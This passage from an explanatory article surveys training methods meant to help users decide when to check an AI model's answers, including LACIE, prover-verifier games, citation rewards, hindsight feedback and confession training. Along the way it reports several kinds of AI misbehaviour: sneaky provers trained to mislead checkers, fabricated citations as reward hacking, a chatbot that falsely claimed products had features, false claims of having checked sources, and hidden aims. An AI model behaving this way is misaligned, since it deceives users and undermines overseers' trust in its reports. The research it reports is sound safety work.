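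The researchers then trained the first model on pairs of its own replies. Right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that the listener rejected shared the top rank. Right answers that the listener rejected ranked below these, and wrong answers that the listener accepted ranked last.

Five people later judged answers that a small model, Mistral-7B, gave before and after this training. The researchers excluded questions whose answers the judges already knew.

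| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. Some of the improvement may come from replies that gave no answer. In a separate automatic test, the share of questions the model left unanswered rose from under 1% to about 25%. The study was small, and the models are long out of date.

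LACIE rewards a model for discouraging checks when its answer is right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, one trained model answered "December", claimed 100% confidence and gave as its reason, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." A user has little reason to check that answer, but the reply also makes the question seem foolish, which could discourage the user from asking another. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that the trained model often stresses how easy a question is, and that users may find this annoying.

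The simulated listener also can only accept or reject a reply. It can't open a link or look something up, so the objective doesn't reward replies that make checking easier. An assistant could do well without ever telling a user where the permit date comes from.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) takes a related approach without retraining the assistant from scratch. It starts with a target confidence level, finds hedging phrases that convey it, and has a model rewrite the answer to match. A group of language models estimated how much confidence each phrase conveys, but human readers may interpret the phrases differently, as Terranova and colleagues' comparison of seven languages suggests.

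### Solutions that a weaker checker can judge

Wording that matches the model's confidence helps users decide when to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to make the check itself easier. Using primary-school maths problems, they trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, could judge.

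The training alternates between the two models:

1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it should give right solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role it should give wrong ones that do.
3. The verifier trains on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it.

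In the helpful role, any right solution gets a higher reward than any wrong one, and more convincing right solutions get higher rewards than less convincing ones. A persuasive wrong answer therefore can't outscore a clumsy right one, whereas it can when raters approve whatever convinces them.

As training went on, people with limited time also became more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. In the model of checking, q rose, whereas it fell when Wen and colleagues trained models on approval. But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to give correct answers, which the researchers call a "legibility tax".

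People also became less accurate at judging the sneaky solutions as the flaws in them grew subtler. Strengthening the verifier requires such solutions, but training a model to write them produces one that can mislead people on request. The developer would have to keep users from accessing that ability.

A more recent version, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), splits the prover into a solver, which is trained only to be correct, and a translator, which turns the solver's solution into a form the verifier can check. The paper reports stable training without a legibility tax. It also proves that in the game's stable outcomes, the translator's output is checkable and faithful to the solver's work. Faithfulness matters because a clear explanation of a different solution would falsely reassure users.

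Both versions suit problems where the reasoning can show whether an answer is right. To check a fact such as a permit deadline, users need a source, however the answer is worded.

### Supported citations

Training can make factual answers easier to check by rewarding an assistant for citing sources, but the reward has to depend on what the sources contain. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) starts from the idea that an invented reference looks as good as a real one to any evaluator who doesn't look it up. If so, training on preferences could encourage invented references even in models that can find real ones. The study is designed to compare successive training stages of the same models, and it includes questions with no correct citation, so any citation a model gives for them must be false.

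Developers of research agents, which search the web and write long reports, now often reward citations separately. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes a typical method. A model divides the report into claims and compares each one with the passages it cites. A claim scores 1 if the passages fully support it, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the model classifies it as not needing one, and 0 otherwise. The overall citation reward combines these scores with a measure of whether the citations refer to passages the agent has collected.

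This second measure is easy to satisfy because it is only the share of the report's citations that lead somewhere. A report with one working citation and 50 unsupported claims would get a perfect score, so the comparison of claims with passages is needed to detect them.

That comparison can miss an error in the detail a user most needs. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes a similar reward, and its judge is instructed to count a claim as fully supported when the source backs "most information" in it, and as partly supported even when a small portion contradicts the source. The sentence "Shop owners must apply to the city's permit office by Friday" could still earn partial credit if the source says Monday but supports the rest.

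Whether sources support the claims can also make up little of the total reward. In *Dr.Credit* (2026), 70% of the reward for a finished report comes from a quality checklist, 15% from citations, and 5% each from format, number of searches and length. Source support makes up 60% of the citation part, or 9% of the total. The length reward rises with report length, up to a cap. This could work against the citations, because in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, long explanations raised readers' confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

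*Dr.Credit* does discourage one way of cheating, which is to pad a good citation with irrelevant ones. Its support score considers whether each source backs the claim on its own as well as whether they all do together, so padding lowers the reward. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) addresses citations that are accurate but don't help answer the question. Its method breaks a question into the separate facts needed to answer it, then rewards the agent for facts that are supported by cited pages and form a chain to the final answer. For the permit, the agent might have to show which permit the shop needs, which office issues it and when that office stops accepting applications.

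Rewarding an assistant for supported claims does not make users open the links. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, more than half of the participants opened no links, and sources made people more confident even in wrong answers. The reward makes that confidence more justified, but it gives the assistant no reason to say which link is worth opening.

### Ratings after the consequences

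Raters could also wait to see what happens. If someone rates the permit answer after the deadline has passed, a wrong date and a $200 loss will count against the assistant however certain it sounded. The consequences reveal every error, as a perfect check on every answer would, so approval in the earlier formula changes from 1 − ekq to 1 − e, and the assistant can raise it only by making fewer errors. An assistant also gains by persuading the user to look up a doubtful date, because the user then avoids the loss.

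Waiting for real consequences is slow and sometimes harmful, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated them. The researchers trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A larger model played the shopper, decided whether to buy, and was then shown whether the product had the feature the shopper needed. It then compared pairs of conversations, and the researchers trained the chatbots on these judgements. For comparison, they trained other chatbots on judgements made before the results appeared.

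In one example, a shopper wanted a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate judgements falsely said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none did.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot with 200 people. The benefit score is −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

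| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost identical, so a developer who measured only that would have seen no reason to prefer the second chatbot. However, the participants chose among set questions, read prepared replies, and were not spending their own money. They had no way to check the chatbot's claims before deciding, so the study shows that hindsight made the advice more honest but not whether it would lead anyone to check.

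Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, as long as the simulated result doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. If the simulator wrongly makes a television break down, the chatbot can't prevent this by praising the television, so it gains nothing from raising false hopes.

An assistant could still exploit what the rater never sees. In the test with people, those who bought nothing received no further information. Under training that worked the same way, a chatbot could talk people out of a good purchase and they would never know. The simulation also has to run long enough for the harm to appear, which may take a day for the wrong television but years for bad advice about a course or a career. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve people's well-being, notes that delayed results are sparse and noisy, so training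 tends to follow immediate, plentiful signals instead.

### Confessions

Feedback given in hindsight can penalise a false report of checking only if the report leads to visible harm. OpenAI's confession training (2025) addresses such reports directly. After its main answer, the model writes a second message about how it did the task, and training rewards that message only for honesty. A model that told the user asking about a permit "I checked the city's website" could then admit that it never opened the site, without losing any of the reward for its answer.

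Keeping the two rewards separate is essential, because a model penalised for admitting a shortcut would learn to hide it. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the trained models rarely failed to report misbehaviour in their confessions. The paper also describes self-report fine-tuning, a related method that taught models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions. After this training, the models were also more likely to admit to hidden aims that researchers had given them.

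A confession helps only if the model can detect what it did wrong. A model that learned only last year's deadline can't detect that the date is outdated, so it can't confess the error. The grader also needs a record of what the model did, or it may reward a plausible confession to a minor fault that leaves out a serious one. If the interface doesn't show the confession, the user sees only the original claim to have checked.

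Training a model to confess could also change how it does its ordinary work, since the same model does both. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest reporting in an add-on that stays off while the main model writes its answer. The add-on therefore doesn't make the main answer worse or more honest, and someone still has to read its report.

### A direct objective

A developer could instead reward the outcome itself. The following objective is a proposal, not an established method. Training would aim to minimise

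L × uncaught errors + c × checks + m × right answers lost

As before, L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer and c is the cost of a check. The third term covers right answers that the user rejects or the assistant withholds, where m is the cost of getting the answer some other way. Without that term, an assistant could bring the total to zero by refusing to answer anything.

A set of 100 answers about permit dates illustrates how the objective treats disclaimers. Ninety have a 1% chance of being wrong, and ten have a 20% chance because they concern cities that often change their deadlines. An uncaught error costs $200, a check costs $5 and finds 80% of errors, and finding a date without help takes $8 of the user's time.

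| What the assistant does | What users do | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no warnings | Check nothing | $580 |
| Adds a disclaimer to every answer | Ignore it | $580 |
| Adds a disclaimer to every answer | Check everything | $616 |
| Points to the date on the ten doubtful answers | Check those ten | $310 |
| Refuses to answer | Find every date themselves | $800 |

The blanket disclaimer has no benefit if users ignore it and worsens the result if they obey it, but a rubric that gave marks for caveats would reward it in both cases. The objective also penalises an assistant for talking users out of checking the ten doubtful dates, because that would raise the cost from $310 to $580.

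Nor does it reward checks for their own sake. Halving both chances of error would cut the cost from $580 to $290 even if nobody checked anything. If an error cost $2,000 instead of $200, checking all 100 answers would cost $1,660, compared with $2,650 for checking only the ten doubtful ones, so the objective would favour the assistant that got users to check more. (Refusing to answer would still cost only $800, because the example treats dates that users find themselves as cheap to find and always right.)

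Parts of this objective have precedents. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses when a system should run a thorough check after seeing the result of a quick one. Its objective adds the rate of thorough checks to weighted rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. These are nearly the same three terms, but the paper uses them to decide when to check, not to train the assistant that writes the answers.

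*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) comes closer to a training objective that rewards inviting checks. It observes that developers usually train an AI adviser to minimise its own errors, and proposes minimising the errors in the decision a person makes after hearing its advice. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) also counts the work of redoing a task when a worker finds an error, which the table leaves out. Redoing a permit date takes seconds, but redoing a program or a report could take longer than the check.

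### Simulated users as the weak point

The direct objective requires knowing how users respond to each reply. Training may need many thousands of these responses, and collecting them from real people is slow and expensive, and could harm those people if the answers are wrong. A developer would probably use models to simulate users, as LACIE and *RLHS* did.

Models that simulate users are not very realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of research in which simulated users, unlike real ones, wrote in a predictable, cooperative and well-organised way. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic.

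An assistant will learn whatever works on the simulator. Suppose a simulated user opens the city's page after any reply containing "please verify", while real users ignore that phrase and open the page only when told what to look for. The assistant might learn to add "please verify" to the ten doubtful dates. The training records would then show a cost of $310, but real users would still lose $580.

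The simulator can also fail to capture how easily people are put off. One that doesn't model embarrassment would keep asking questions after the assistant gave a hurt-sounding reply to "Are you sure?", so training would not penalise the reply. A simulator that modelled only the number of checks would also miss an effect of warmth. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, warmth seemed to make people more willing to follow wrong answers without changing how often they checked.

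Developers could reduce these problems by fitting user simulators to recordings of what people open and change, then testing the trained assistant on new people. The test has to let those people decide whether to check the assistant's answers. The people who judged LACIE's answers could only accept or reject them, so even a large version of that study would not show whether the simulator predicted when people check.

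### What the written standards ask for

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave and use them in training. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) asks for more than the well-placed hedges described earlier. It says the assistant should, by default, be open about what it knows, how confident it is and what it has done, especially where a user might be surprised. The assistant therefore should not claim to have checked something when it hasn't. When the details are long, it should give the main points first and provide a fuller record on request.

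One of its examples is close to an ideal invitation to check. A user asks for a poem in which each line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables. The assistant writes it, says that it has tried to keep to the count, and adds that the user "may want to double check". The warning is about one specific property, which the user can easily test. In another example, it is a fault to write "127 species" when the evidence supports only "over 100" or a range.

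In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks the assistant to express doubt in ordinary phrases such as "I think" and to avoid percentages unless someone asks for them, but RLCR, a calibration training method, trains models to state their confidence as a percentage. A developer who used both would need a reliable way to turn a figure such as 60% into words, and models have been inconsistent in how they use such words.

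Only an explicit instruction can override the defaults on honesty and avoiding sycophancy, but context alone can override the guideline on expressing uncertainty. A user who asks for short, punchy answers might therefore get fewer warnings without asking for fewer.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also says Claude should try to be calibrated and avoid sounding more or less sure than it is. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who just wants working code need not get a programming lesson, but someone who wants to learn should get help with learning. Anthropic also wants Claude to encourage independent thinking, and wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether that trust is warranted.

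This last aim is close to well-aimed checking, since it allows users to rely on an assistant that is nearly always right. The Model Spec addresses independent judgement through the user's goals. By default, the assistant should assume that these include learning and finding the truth, briefly mention any conflict with them, and then respect the user's decision. Neither approach specifies how often an assistant should interrupt someone who wants only a date.

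### How far anyone has tested them

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to the document and can't cover every situation. In March 2026 it released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios designed to cover as many of the document's statements as possible, with a few examples for each. Newer models followed the document more closely than older ones, though a small part of the improvement arose because OpenAI tested the older models against rules written after their release.

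A few examples per statement can reveal a broad failure, but not how a model behaves across different wordings and long conversations. Sturgeon and colleagues found that small additions to a message could change how often a model asked clarifying questions. Such additions could also change how often a model gives warnings.

The Model Spec can also be flawed. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) looked for situations in which no reply could satisfy two of the Model Spec's rules at once. They divided the document into 405 rules, grouped related rules of equal authority, and had a language model search each group for conflicts. To report a conflict, the model had to describe a specific situation and explain why nothing else in the document resolved it.

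The search found 13 possible conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. One concerned sycophantic reassurance, which can make users feel no need to check an answer. OpenAI responded positively and began discussing the conflicts internally. When two rules conflict, a model can lose points on a test whatever it does, and training on both rules can push it toward opposite behaviors.

Xie and colleagues examined the text of the rules, and OpenAI's scenarios examine what models write, but neither involves observing users. The Model Spec ties warnings to their effect on what users do, so a full test would also have to record whether people who were given a warning then checked the right thing.
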